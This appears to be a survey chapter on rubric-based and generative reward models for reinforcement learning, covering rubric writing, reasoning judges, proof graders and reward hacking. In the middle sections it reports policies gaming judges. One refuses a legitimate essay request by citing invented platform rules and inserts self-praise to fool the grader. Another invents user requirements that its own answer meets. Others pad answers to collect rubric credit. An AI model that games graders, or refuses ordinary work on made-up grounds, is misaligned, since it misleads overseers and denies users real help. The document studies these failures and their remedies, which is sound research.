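During training, GPT-4.1 compares the policy's reports on the same question, along with the sources retrieved for each. It adds positive criteria for useful new information and negative ones for bad habits, such as copying sources word for word to improve citation accuracy. To stop the rubric from growing indefinitely, the program discards added criteria on which every report scores the same and keeps those whose scores vary most. A possible drawback is that the criterion against copying drops out once the policy stops copying, because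 every report then scores the same on it. The policy could then start copying again until GPT-4.1 adds another criterion against it.

DR Tulu averaged 65.6 on four benchmarks, up from 53.9 before reinforcement learning and slightly above the 64.9 of OpenAI's Deep Research. Deep Research scored higher on three of the four, but DR Tulu scored 88.3 against 79.6 on the fourth, a scientific literature benchmark that also grades citations. On that benchmark, DR Tulu costs about 0.2 cents per question, compared with $1.80 for Deep Research.

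The evolving criteria raised the average by at most two points over the initial search-based rubrics. Giving the rubric writer search results also had a modest effect. In shorter runs with fixed rubrics, an earlier version of the model improved from 54.7 to 55.6 with rubrics written without search, to 56.7 with rubrics written with search, and to only 54.8 with one general rubric for all questions.

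The rubric writer doesn't have to be stronger than the policy. Shao and colleagues built DR Tulu from Qwen3-8B. When they also used Qwen3-8B as the rubric writer and judge, in place of two GPT models, the average score rose by 4.4 points after 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, compared with 5.7 points with the GPT models. Qwen3-8B could probably write useful criteria because it was given several answers at once, whereas the policy writes each answer without access to the others.

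### Rewriting the question

Some prompts are too vague for anyone to write a good rubric. *QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks what testosterone level is safe for men. A model told to make the question more specific changed it to one about the upper limit in a particular 2018 guideline. The model then wrote six criteria about that guideline. All four of the policy's sampled responses failed every criterion, so they gave the policy no training signal.

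QUBRIC instead begins with what a good answer should contain. Four strong models answer the original question, and a model extracts the key points from their answers. It selects one or two and writes a realistic scenario that requires a reader to work them out. The testosterone question became a case about an Olympic powerlifter with a reading of 1,450 ng/dL. QUBRIC also compares a strong model's response with the policy's and turns the differences into criteria, such as ruling out natural causes. Ten of the 13 criteria for the new question separated the policy's responses. Finally, a filter keeps only questions that the policy passes 20% to 50% of the time.

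QUBRIC also tries to put the knowledge needed for grading into the criteria. A judge can easily check whether a response says that hydrogen bonding makes water expand when it freezes, but if the criterion asks only for a scientifically accurate explanation, the judge has to know the science. Judges from different model families agreed more on the more explicit criteria (average Cohen's kappa of 0.72) than on the vaguer ones (0.61), though only 59 judgments involved the vaguer ones.

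In the main experiment, training on narrowed prompts raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on Arena-Hard's difficult prompts from 71.0 to 76.5. Training with rubrics for the original prompts instead lowered it to 68.6. Rewording the prompts without narrowing them lowered it to 67.1, so clearer phrasing didn't cause the gain. The creative-writing score rose from 51.6 to 58.9, even though the model had trained on narrow scenarios with short answers. Its score on IFEval's format checks fell from 84.0 to 82.3.

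## What does a reward model gain by reasoning before it scores?

Most rubrics are written before the judge reads a response, but a generative reward model works out the criteria while grading and writes an assessment before giving a score.

### A number or a written assessment

A preference model gives no reasons for its score, and running it again on the same text produces the same score. A generative reward model writes out its reasoning before it scores. Given two answers to the man with crushing chest pain, it might write that urgency matters more than sympathy, note that only the first answer tells him to call an ambulance, and score the answers 8 and 3. The reasoning becomes part of the model's input as it continues, so the score can depend on conclusions it reached along the way. *RightDiff* (2026) distinguishes these models from judges that haven't been trained to grade, but many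 papers call both "judges".

A reward model that writes out its reasoning uses far more computation than one that only returns a number. Its scores are also coarser, so the rollouts in a group are more likely to all get the same score, which leaves GRPO with nothing to learn from. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026) describes a trade-off between these models and preference models, which give flexible numerical scores but rely on superficial cues. It proposes a hybrid that reasons in text and then outputs a number.

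Preference models have also improved. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) lists an average score of 83.2 on three tests of reward models for a recent preference model with 8 billion parameters, compared with 76.9 for an older one with 27 billion.

### DeepSeek-GRM

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, April 2025) described DeepSeek-GRM, a generative reward model built on Google's Gemma-2-27B. The reward model writes principles for the prompt, critiques each response against them, and scores each response from 1 to 10.

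A preliminary test suggested that the principles were worth improving. On a set of hard chat comparisons, the original Gemma model picked the better response 59.1% of the time without principles and 64.0% with principles it wrote itself. It reached 68.0% with principles from GPT-4o, but the researchers had kept only those that led to correct choices, so that figure is closer to an upper limit than to what a model could achieve unaided.

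In the first of two training stages, the researchers sampled several assessments of each comparison and fine-tuned the model on those that scored the best response highest. They dropped comparisons that the model always got right. For some prompts, they also told the model which response was best before it wrote its critique, but it then sometimes took shortcuts.

The second stage used GRPO. An assessment received a reward of 1 if it gave the best response the highest score and −1 otherwise. In effect, this is RLVR applied to grading, because a program can check whether the model chose the eulogy that the preference label favors, even though it can't judge whether a eulogy is good. The reward doesn't depend on the principles or the critique, so a bad argument that leads to the right choice gets the same reward as a good one.

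DeepSeek-GRM's grading can improve when it scores the same responses repeatedly, because each run can produce different principles. The researchers shuffle the responses before each run and add up the scores. With 32 runs, the total can range from 32 to 320, which also makes ties less likely. A second model, the meta reward model, reads each assessment and predicts whether it is correct. The researchers then add up only the scores from the half of the assessments that this model rates highest.

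The table gives average results on a group of reward-model benchmarks.

| Assessments per comparison | All scores added | Best half added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.9 | – |
| 8 | 70.6 | 72.0 |
| 32 | 71.0 | 72.8 |

GPT-4o scored 71.3, and a preference model trained from the same Gemma model on compatible data scored 68.6. When DeepSeek-GRM wrote no principles, its score with eight assessments fell from 70.6 to 68.0. The preference model scored higher than DeepSeek-GRM's best setup on the benchmark with checkable answers (66.7 against 63.2), but much lower on another (57.9 against 70.3).

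The researchers compared repeated grading with larger models on only one benchmark, Reward Bench. Adding up 32 assessments from the 27-billion-parameter model roughly matched one assessment from a 671-billion-parameter model, and using the meta reward model with eight assessments did better still. The 32 runs of the small model probably take more computation than one run of the large model, which uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token. DeepSeek-R1, which writes long chains of thought, did worse on a sample of 300 comparisons than a 236-billion-parameter model that had completed only the first training stage, so skill at mathematical reasoning doesn't automatically make a model a good grader.

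All of these tests use fixed responses. Liu, Wang and colleagues leave using the model as a reward in reinforcement learning to future work.

### A better grader isn't always a better reward

*RRC* (2026) trained a preference model and a generative one from the same small Llama model on the same labels. The generative model ranked responses much more accurately, but using it as the reward in reinforcement learning improved results only marginally. The paper attributes this to the generative model having learned to choose between responses, while reinforcement learning needs a score for each one.

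In March 2026, Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale published a larger experiment in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They followed the design of Gao and colleagues, in which a strong model stands in for human judgment. Their gold standard was GPT-OSS-120B, which reasoned at length and scored each response from 0 to 9. They used about 164,000 of its scores to train smaller judges from Qwen3 models.

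The ordinary judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to output the score directly. The reasoning judges, with up to 8 billion, first learned to imitate GPT-OSS-120B's written reasoning as well as its scores. They then trained with GRPO, receiving a reward of 1 − e²/81 for a score that was off by e points. The researchers used each judge to train three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps. To avoid ties, each policy's reward was the average of the possible scores, weighted by the judge's probability for each.

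Training against the ordinary judges led to the familiar over-optimisation. Most policies eventually received the maximum score of 9 from the judge they trained against, while their scores from GPT-OSS-120B first rose and then collapsed. Larger judges delayed the collapse, but neither they nor a KL penalty prevented it.

With reasoning judges of 4 or 8 billion parameters, the policies' scores from GPT-OSS-120B kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply. By this gold score, training appears successful.

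### How the policies earned their scores

The researchers then read the outputs of a Llama-3.1-8B policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. One user had asked for at least 350 words on habits to change to become successful. The policy refused, claiming that the platform's rules forbid writing essays. It then added a line marking the end of its response, a note saying that the refusal was correct and well explained, and a made-up rule banning this exact request. GPT-OSS-120B accepted the made-up rule as real and gave the response a 9.

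The policy used this strategy consistently across more than 100 examples the researchers inspected. The judges scored these outputs highly, but they were useless to the person asking. The published example comes from step 1,100, so the slower improvement early in training may have been real, but the sudden rise in scores is not evidence of better answers.

The researchers had already found such tricks in preliminary runs and written rules against them into the judge's prompt. They tried several more prompt changes, some aimed at this exact pattern, but the pattern still fooled GPT-OSS-120B.

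The trick also worked on a different model, GPT-4.1, which judges the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2 by comparing each response with one from Gemini 2.0 Flash. The Llama policy scored 89.6% on that part, compared with 92.4% for OpenAI's o3 and 85.2% for Gemini 2.5. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts, and the two Qwen policies didn't reach the Llama policy's level on the benchmark.

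Training with a reasoning judge that compared responses in pairs produced an even more successful Llama policy, which scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts. This policy added requirements to the user's request, and its own response happened to meet them. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as the user's and penalized the other response for missing them.

### Why the reasoning judges seemed better

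The researchers also varied how they trained the judges. The table shows agreement with GPT-OSS-120B as Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100, so a score of 100 means perfect agreement.

| Judge | Agreement with GPT-OSS-120B | Policies' final scores from GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 14B | 87.8 | Low |
| Ordinary, 14B, with rubrics | 89.7 | Low |
| Reasoning, 8B, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Low |
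| Reasoning, 4B, imitation first | 85.9 | High |
| Reasoning, 8B, imitation first | 89.3 | High |

A judge's agreement with GPT-OSS-120B doesn't predict how well the policies trained against that judge will perform. When GPT-OSS-120B wrote a rubric for each prompt, the ordinary judge agreed with it more than any reasoning judge did, but policies trained against the ordinary judge still over-optimised. Reasoning alone wasn't enough either, because the 8-billion-parameter judge that never saw GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning produced policies that scored poorly, even though it matched the agreement of the 4-billion-parameter judge that did see it.

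Longer reasoning helped. Judges that imitated low-effort reasoning, which averaged 43 tokens, led to worse over-optimisation than judges that imitated medium-effort reasoning, which averaged 200 tokens. Judges that imitated high-effort reasoning, which averaged 982 tokens, produced the best results.

Liu, Yu and colleagues conclude that supervising a judge's reasoning may be critical. A less encouraging explanation is that a small judge trained to reason like GPT-OSS-120B, the gold-standard judge, also learns to make the same mistakes. An exploit that works on the small judge would then also work on the gold standard, while an exploit for an ordinary judge often works only on that judge. If so, the reasoning judges were no harder to exploit, and the experiment's main safeguard, a separate gold score, failed because the two graders were too similar.

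*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found the opposite ranking in story writing, which fits this explanation. Its gold standard was a 32-billion-parameter model that had learned from Reddit votes and gave its verdicts without reasoning. On pairs of human-written stories, reasoning judges agreed with this model more often than verdict-only judges did at every size tested. But policies trained with verdict-only judges reached the higher peak rating in seven of eight setups. Their average lead was 126 Elo points, which on the usual scale means winning about two thirds of comparisons.

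In both studies, the judges that performed better worked the same way as the gold standard. The reasoning judges in the story study had also learned from verdicts alone, like the ones that failed at Meta. Raychev and colleagues acknowledge that shared preferences could explain part of their result. A different model compared 80 pairs of stories and preferred the one from answer-only training in 42, about what chance would give. Highly rated stories could also be repetitive. In one setup, 94% of the stories from the best answer-only policy began with the same line.

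Neither study had people compare the policies' outputs. Yang and colleagues warn that policies and evaluators can adapt to one another while performance under independent criteria stagnates or declines, and only a grader outside that feedback loop can detect this.

### Proofs as a test case

Mathematical proofs are a fairer test of graders that reason before scoring, because experts largely agree on what counts as a valid proof. Checking final answers with a program isn't enough, since many proof problems have no final answer to compare, and a model can reach a correct answer through faulty logic.

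Programs can check proofs written in a formal language such as Lean. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) rewards a policy for individual valid steps as well as for complete proofs. But mathematicians usually write proofs in ordinary language, and a grader then has to find any gaps in an argument that may run for pages.

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained such a grader. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model attempt them, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound one with minor errors or omissions got 0.5, and a fatally flawed one got 0. The grader had to list a proof's problems and predict the expert's score, and its reward was 1 minus the difference between its prediction and that score.

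That reward had the same weakness as DeepSeek-GRM's. If a proof deserved 0, the grader could earn the full reward by scoring it 0 and citing an error that didn't exist. The researchers therefore had experts rate the grader's written objections and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, on those ratings. It checks whether the alleged errors are real and whether they justify the score. The researchers multiplied the grader's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so the grader could no longer earn the full reward with an invented objection. The average rating of the grader's objections rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores were no less accurate, though these ratings came from the meta-verifier itself.

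### A prover that has to grade itself

The prover, the model that writes the proofs, used the grader as its reward. When asked to check its own work, it tended to call a proof correct even if the grader could easily find the flaws. So the researchers made it write a self-assessment after each proof and rewarded both parts. If the output has the right format, the reward is

R = 0.76 · s + 0.24 · (1 − |s′ − s|) · m

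where s is the grader's score for the proof, s′ is the score the prover gave itself, and m is the meta-verifier's rating of the self-assessment.

Suppose m is 1. A fatally flawed proof then receives a reward of 0.24 if the prover's self-assessment reports the flaw and 0 if it rates the proof as perfect. A proof with a minor gap receives 0.62 if the self-assessment is accurate and 0.50 if it rates the proof as perfect. Only a complete proof with an accurate self-assessment receives 1, so the prover gets a higher reward for reporting an error and a still higher one for fixing it.

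As the prover improved, its errors became harder to find, and the grader needed new training examples. The researchers ran the grader many times on each new proof and had the meta-verifier check every objection. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the assessments that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If it confirmed no objections, the proof received a score of 1. The program discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. This procedure replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training, and the researchers report that its scores agreed well with expert judgment in spot checks.

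The finished model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a gold-medal result. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs, which makes the results far more convincing than if another language model had graded them. The results depended on extra computation for each problem as well as training. The model began with 64 proofs, assessed each one 64 times, and revised the best for up to 16 rounds.

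### A smaller prover

In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter prover. They first fine-tuned a Qwen3 model on 7,500 proofs from DeepSeekMath-V2, then trained it using GRPO, with a 20-billion-parameter version of GPT-OSS as the judge. The judge scored each proof from 0 to 7 using a marking scheme that Gemini 3 Pro had written for that problem. The scheme gave points for intermediate results and deducted them for known mistakes.

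Gemini 3 Pro graded the first two tests in the table. The third has final answers that can be checked. In the fourth row, the prover combined and revised many attempts, using about 22 times as many tokens on the first test.

| Model | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 20.4 | 19.5 | 55.8 |
| After fine-tuning | 39.5 | 33.3 | 57.5 |
| After reinforcement learning | 40.0 | 44.9 | 67.5 |
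| With repeated revision | 56.9 | 62.6 | 76.5 |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 (685B) | 57.9 | 60.6 | 75.8 |

Before the extra revision, almost all the improvement on IMO-ProofBench came from imitating DeepSeekMath-V2. Reinforcement learning added 11.6 points on ProofBench and 10 on IMO-AnswerBench. The IMO-AnswerBench gain is the stronger evidence, because a persuasive but wrong argument gets no credit on that benchmark.

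The researchers also looked for the kind of trick that had fooled GPT-OSS-120B. An experienced evaluator from their team read a sample of the proofs and found no clear sign of reward hacking. The evaluator's scores agreed with Gemini's on most problems, though Gemini's were occasionally a little higher. The one large disagreement was over a 2025 Olympiad problem, on which Gemini gave a much higher score to a long calculation with an algebraic error and too many gaps.

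## How do models game rubrics and judges, and what reduces it?

A policy can raise its rubric score in two ways without writing better answers. The judge may credit criteria that the response doesn't meet, or the response may meet the criteria while getting worse in ways the rubric doesn't mention. A more accurate judge should reduce mistaken credit, but it can't make up for criteria missing from the rubric.

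Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured the two problems separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts and 19,800 science prompts, using rubrics from RubricHub. In each run, one model, the training verifier, graded every rollout. The verifier was GPT-4o-mini in some runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in others. Three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), whose grades did not affect training, used the same rubrics to grade the policy's responses at regular checkpoints.

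Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority of this panel on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1% in both. GPT-4o-mini gave credit that the panel would have refused in 10.3% of all its medical judgments and 19.8% of all its science judgments. These rates would be higher if calculated only over the criteria that the panel considered unmet.

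### Credit for criteria the response doesn't meet

To track gaming during training, the researchers defined an exploitation rate. Every 25 steps, they found the criteria that the training verifier now credited but hadn't credited at the previous checkpoint. They then calculated

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

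Suppose the policy's answer to the man with chest pain newly gets credit for telling him to call an ambulance (weight 1.0), telling him what to do while he waits (0.7) and acknowledging his fear (0.3). If all three judges find no advice on waiting, the exploitation rate is 0.7/2.0, or 35%. If even one of them accepts it, the rate is zero, so the measure is conservative.

With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. When the researchers repeated the medical run with larger policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, keeping GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the rate again started near 39% and climbed by about 25 points.

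Some of this is ordinary grading error, which would occur even if the policy weren't changing. The rise is better evidence of gaming, although it could partly reflect having fewer real improvements left to credit. HealthBench uses different rubrics and a different judge, and its scores suggest that the policy did get worse. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain (the paper says a quarter). With GPT-OSS-120B, the score reached 31.9% and ended at 31.6%.

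The researchers used GPT-5.4 to describe why the verifiers were wrong in 53,447 cases, then sorted the descriptions into three groups. In 36.0% of cases, the verifier gave full credit for meeting part of a criterion. One criterion required at least three items, each with an explanation, and the verifier accepted several items without checking for the explanations. In 34.6%, it gave credit for something the response did not state, such as the reason for a recommendation. In the remaining 29.4%, it accepted a related idea or the right general topic in place of the exact claim. For example, it might accept general remarks about heart health when the criterion requires the response to say that the man may be having a heart attack.

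GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions were nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. The policy probably learned to write long answers that touch on many topics, which give any verifier more chances to make its usual mistakes. It doesn't seem to have found a single trick, unlike the policies that collapsed into empty answers and fooled judges that had reference answers.

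The panel makes mistakes too. On about 3,200 criterion-level expert labels in each domain, its members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on macro-F1, which weights passes and fails equally. GPT-OSS-120B scored about 80 in both domains, similar to the panel members, so some of the 15% to 28% of new credits that the panel rejected may have been correct. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, only about three to seven points below the panel members, even though its training runs went much worse.

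### Higher scores for worse answers

Better grading didn't make the final medical policy better overall. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare responses from the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B and the untrained model on 500 prompts. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't. Since the same three models judged both times, a weak verifier can't explain the reversal.

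Without the rubric, the judges also rated the responses from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

These judges had a rubric of sorts. Their instructions listed conciseness as a quality to rate, told them to pay special attention to false claims, and said that a long list with several errors should score lower than a shorter, accurate response. That standard is sensible for medical advice, but it penalizes what the training had encouraged. The reversal was also much weaker on HealthBench conversations, where the overall rating fell only from 4.64 to 4.41. Excluding ties, a majority of the judges preferred the untrained model on 57% of those prompts.

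Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the cause is what the rubrics reward. They used a language model to classify 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded a response for including something, such as a fact, a warning or a type of formatting. Only 8.6% rewarded it for being correct or for leaving something out. This imbalance is hard to avoid, because a rubric writer can list the facts a good answer contains but not every way an answer could mislead.

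As one would expect, the policy's answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters, and the share of criteria it met for including something rose from 27.6% to 42.5%. Its success on the other criteria slipped from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was on safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%.

This evidence is correlational. For a given prompt, checkpoints that met more of the inclusion criteria also tended to make more false claims, with a correlation of 0.20. But the correlation with the share of claims that were false was −0.01, so the policy may have made more errors because it made more claims. The researchers didn't retrain the policy on rubrics with more penalties, which would have tested their explanation directly. They also ran each setup only once, so it isn't clear how much the results vary between runs.

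A stronger verifier still reduced the loss in quality. In medicine, overall quality fell by 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and by 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

### Knowing when to stop

If quality peaks before the training reward does, a developer could stop training when quality peaks. Finding that point with three frontier judges is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which uses only the policy's own probabilities.

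They put the rubric in the policy's prompt and have it write ten responses. They then measure how probable the policy finds those same responses with and without the rubric:

gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

If the averages are −1.1 and −0.8, the gap is −0.3. A gap closer to zero means that what the policy writes without seeing the rubric is closer to what it would write with the rubric in view. The untrained model already had much of the necessary ability. With the medical criteria in its prompt, the panel scored it 0.75, while the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini never got above 0.38 without them.

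The gap followed the panel's scores closely in all four main runs, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and peaked within 100 steps of their peak. GPT-4o-mini's scores kept rising until the end or close to it, so they were not useful as a warning. But the benefit of stopping on time was small. Across the three sizes of medical policy, choosing the checkpoint by the gap lost at most 0.13% of the panel's reward, while choosing by the training reward lost between 0.45% and 1.81%.

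The signal also can't detect what the rubric leaves out, because its target is whatever the policy writes when it follows the rubric. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the gap kept improving through the final checkpoint, so a developer relying on this signal would have continued training, even though the judges without a rubric rated that checkpoint below the untrained model.

### Dropping criteria at random

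Shan and Shao describe rubric gaming as overfitting to one fixed set of criteria. Dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting in neural networks, switches off random units during training so that the network can't depend on any one of them. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to criteria. At every training step, the method ignores a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria but always keeps at least three. It scores all the rollouts for a prompt on the same subset so that GRPO can still compare them. In a September 2026 blog post presenting the method, Scale Labs calls it a one-line fix.

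Dropout gives the policy a noisier signal for exploiting one criterion than for improving on several, without changing which responses the reward favors on average. Suppose two responses each score one point above their group's average before any division by the standard deviation. One leads by a full point on a single criterion, and the other leads by 0.2 points on each of five. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both leads average half a point, but the lead's standard deviation is 0.5 for the first response and only 0.22 for the second. The researchers present this only as an intuition for why dropout might work.

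They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs at least 20 times as much per token, graded the models' test responses. The table shows Claude's scores for the eight-billion-parameter model on the harder part of HealthBench and on ResearchQA, a set of questions about research fields.

| Criteria dropped | HealthBench-Hard, best | HealthBench-Hard, steps 400–600 | ResearchQA, best | ResearchQA, steps 400–600 |
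|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. On ResearchQA, the ordinary policy had lost 21.5 points from its peak by step 600, and the policy with 50% dropout had lost 16.4. Stopping early would have worked better, since the ordinary policy's best checkpoint scored about ten points above the dropout policy's late-training average. Dropout is more useful to a developer who can't tell when to stop, or who wants to keep training for another reason.

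The gain on HealthBench-Hard was only two points, with one run per setting. Dropping 50% of the rubric criteria made no difference on that test for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, and dropping 60% made the larger model slightly worse than dropping none.

Late in training without dropout, responses consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every science response ran to the length limit. Dropout reduced this failure and helped most on criteria that required substance. On ResearchQA, scores improved more on criteria about comparisons, limitations and impact than on those requiring examples.

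One weakness is that rubrics often contain redundant criteria. If two criteria reward the same behavior, dropping each with 50% probability removes both only a quarter of the time. Yang and colleagues also tried dropping similar criteria together, which raised Claude's scores further at every model size.

Yang and colleagues compared dropout with POW3R, a method from *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* (Tyagi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) that directs training towards the criteria the current policy can learn from. On HealthBench-Hard, POW3R averaged 27.0 late in training, below the 28.2 with unchanged rewards, though its best checkpoint was about as good as the others'. Yang and colleagues suspect that the criteria on which rollouts differ most are often those the policy is learning to game, so giving them more weight speeds up the gaming.

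### Changing how the points add up

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the problem to the weighted sum rather than to missing criteria. A sum lets several easy additions make up for a serious omission, such as not mentioning an ambulance in the chest-pain example.

The paper's alternative, ProRubric, sorts a rubric's criteria into two to five groups called protocol-level dimensions. In emergency medicine, these might cover ruling out dangerous conditions, choosing tests, and deciding where the patient should go. A response earns a group's combined weight only if it meets every criterion in the group. Each group also has a failure clause, which denies the credit if, for example, the response delays urgent care.

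Suppose the chest-pain rubric puts the ambulance, the possible heart attack and the warning against driving in one emergency group with a total weight of 2.9, and the advice on waiting and the sympathy in a second group with a total weight of 1.0. The response that leaves out the ambulance now earns nothing from the first group, so its score falls from 0.74 to 1.0/3.9, or 0.26. The response that leaves out only the advice and sympathy still scores 0.74.

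The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts and scored it on coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the ordinary HealthBench score. Appropriateness uses separate criteria that physicians agreed on and that were not used in training, such as whether the response states an emergency referral clearly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded both. The trained policies' scores are averages over three runs.

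| How the criteria became a reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Original criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score from 1 to 10 | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

The weighted sum produced the same reversal that Mahmoud and colleagues found. When someone wrote only "My baby has a fever", the policy trained with the weighted sum replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. One criterion was that the referral shouldn't be buried in a long text. The policy trained with ProRubric met both criteria in 5,300 characters.

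Still, ProRubric recovered only 10.8 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness lost under the weighted sum, no better than asking the judge for one overall score. The overall score is the implicit aggregation that Gunjal and colleagues had already tested, and it doesn't need groups or failure clauses. The results support the claim that adding up separate verdicts is harmful, but not that a rubric has to follow the stages of a medical protocol. In science, however, ProRubric recovered 7.5 points, while the overall score recovered at most 3.2.

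The paper argues that length didn't cause the loss of appropriateness, because halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter without reversing it. But the policy had been writing about four times as much as the untrained model, so its shortened answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's. Even ProRubric's answers averaged 9,800 characters, up from 3,000 before training, because the policy can still earn points by adding material for another group.

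The study's strongest result came from SFT, without a rubric reward, on high-scoring responses released with RubricHub. This raised appropriateness to 66.3 and HealthBench to 35.1, about the same coverage as ProRubric, but lowered scores by more than five points on each of two multiple-choice tests, one in medicine and one in science.

Judges without a rubric disagreed so much that it is hard to say whether the trained policies were better overall. In science, when DeepSeek-V4-Pro had a clear preference, it chose the untrained model over the weighted-sum policy only 1.2% of the time, while GPT-5.6-luna chose the untrained model 90.3% of the time. In medicine, the two judges also disagreed about whether ProRubric's policy beat the untrained model. In writing, both almost always preferred the trained policy, but a bias toward machine-written prose could explain that.

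Another experiment in the same paper, which required no training, shows what a rubric rewards. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and measured how the reward changed, in points out of 100.

| Edit | Weighted sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless, risky test | +0.3 | −5.8 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 | −2.2 |

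Under the weighted sum, deleting the most important advice affected the reward no more than a harmless paraphrase, which changed it by about one point. ProRubric penalized the needless test because its failure clauses ruled that test out. This also supports Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation, since regrouping criteria can't penalize something that none of them mention.

### Predicting which loophole a policy will find

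Such edits show what increases the reward, but a policy can exploit only patterns it produces. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, define a pattern's exposure as how often the policy produces it multiplied by how often the judge accepts it. Developers can measure both rates before training.

With 256 responses per training step, a pattern that appears in 4% of responses and fools the judge 60% of the time would earn about 6.1 false rewards per step. A pattern that appears in only 1% but fools the judge 90% of the time would earn about 2.3. This difference in exposure predicts that the policy will exploit the more common pattern first, even though the other fools the judge more reliably.

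The researchers tested this on mathematics problems with reference answers, using 14 empty or manipulative patterns, such as a lone bracket or a claim that the answer is correct. Policies exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first pattern the policy exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern was also the one the judge accepted most often in only six of these runs, and the one the policy produced most often in only two.

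Exploitation happened only on hard problems, where an accepted trick may be the only response in its group to get a reward. It therefore received about 2.6 times the advantage it would have on an easy problem.

Only 19 of the untrained model's 174,760 responses matched any of the patterns, so the researchers first used SFT to teach the policy to write them. Without this step, no exploitation appeared within 300 steps of training. In the main runs, the patterns made up about a quarter of the SFT examples. The prediction also held in all six later runs in which two patterns made up only 3% to 3.8% of the examples. The study covers one policy of 1.5 billion parameters, and the method can only rank patterns that somebody has thought to test.

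No one has yet shown that exposure predicts rubric gaming. The question may be more urgent for rubrics, because a model can game them without first learning strange phrases. Even before training, models often add disclaimers or mention topics without explaining them, and a weak judge often rewards these habits.

Closing the most likely loophole may not be enough to prevent gaming. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited in two earlier runs, it exploited a different one. This happened only 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 steps later in the other.

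## How do developers combine several kinds of reward in one training run?

A general-purpose model has to solve equations, refuse dangerous requests and draft letters, and no single grader suits all three tasks. Developers therefore use several graders in one run. An early published example is the last reinforcement learning stage of DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* writes the reward for a batch of prompts as a sum:

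reward = reasoning reward + general reward + language reward

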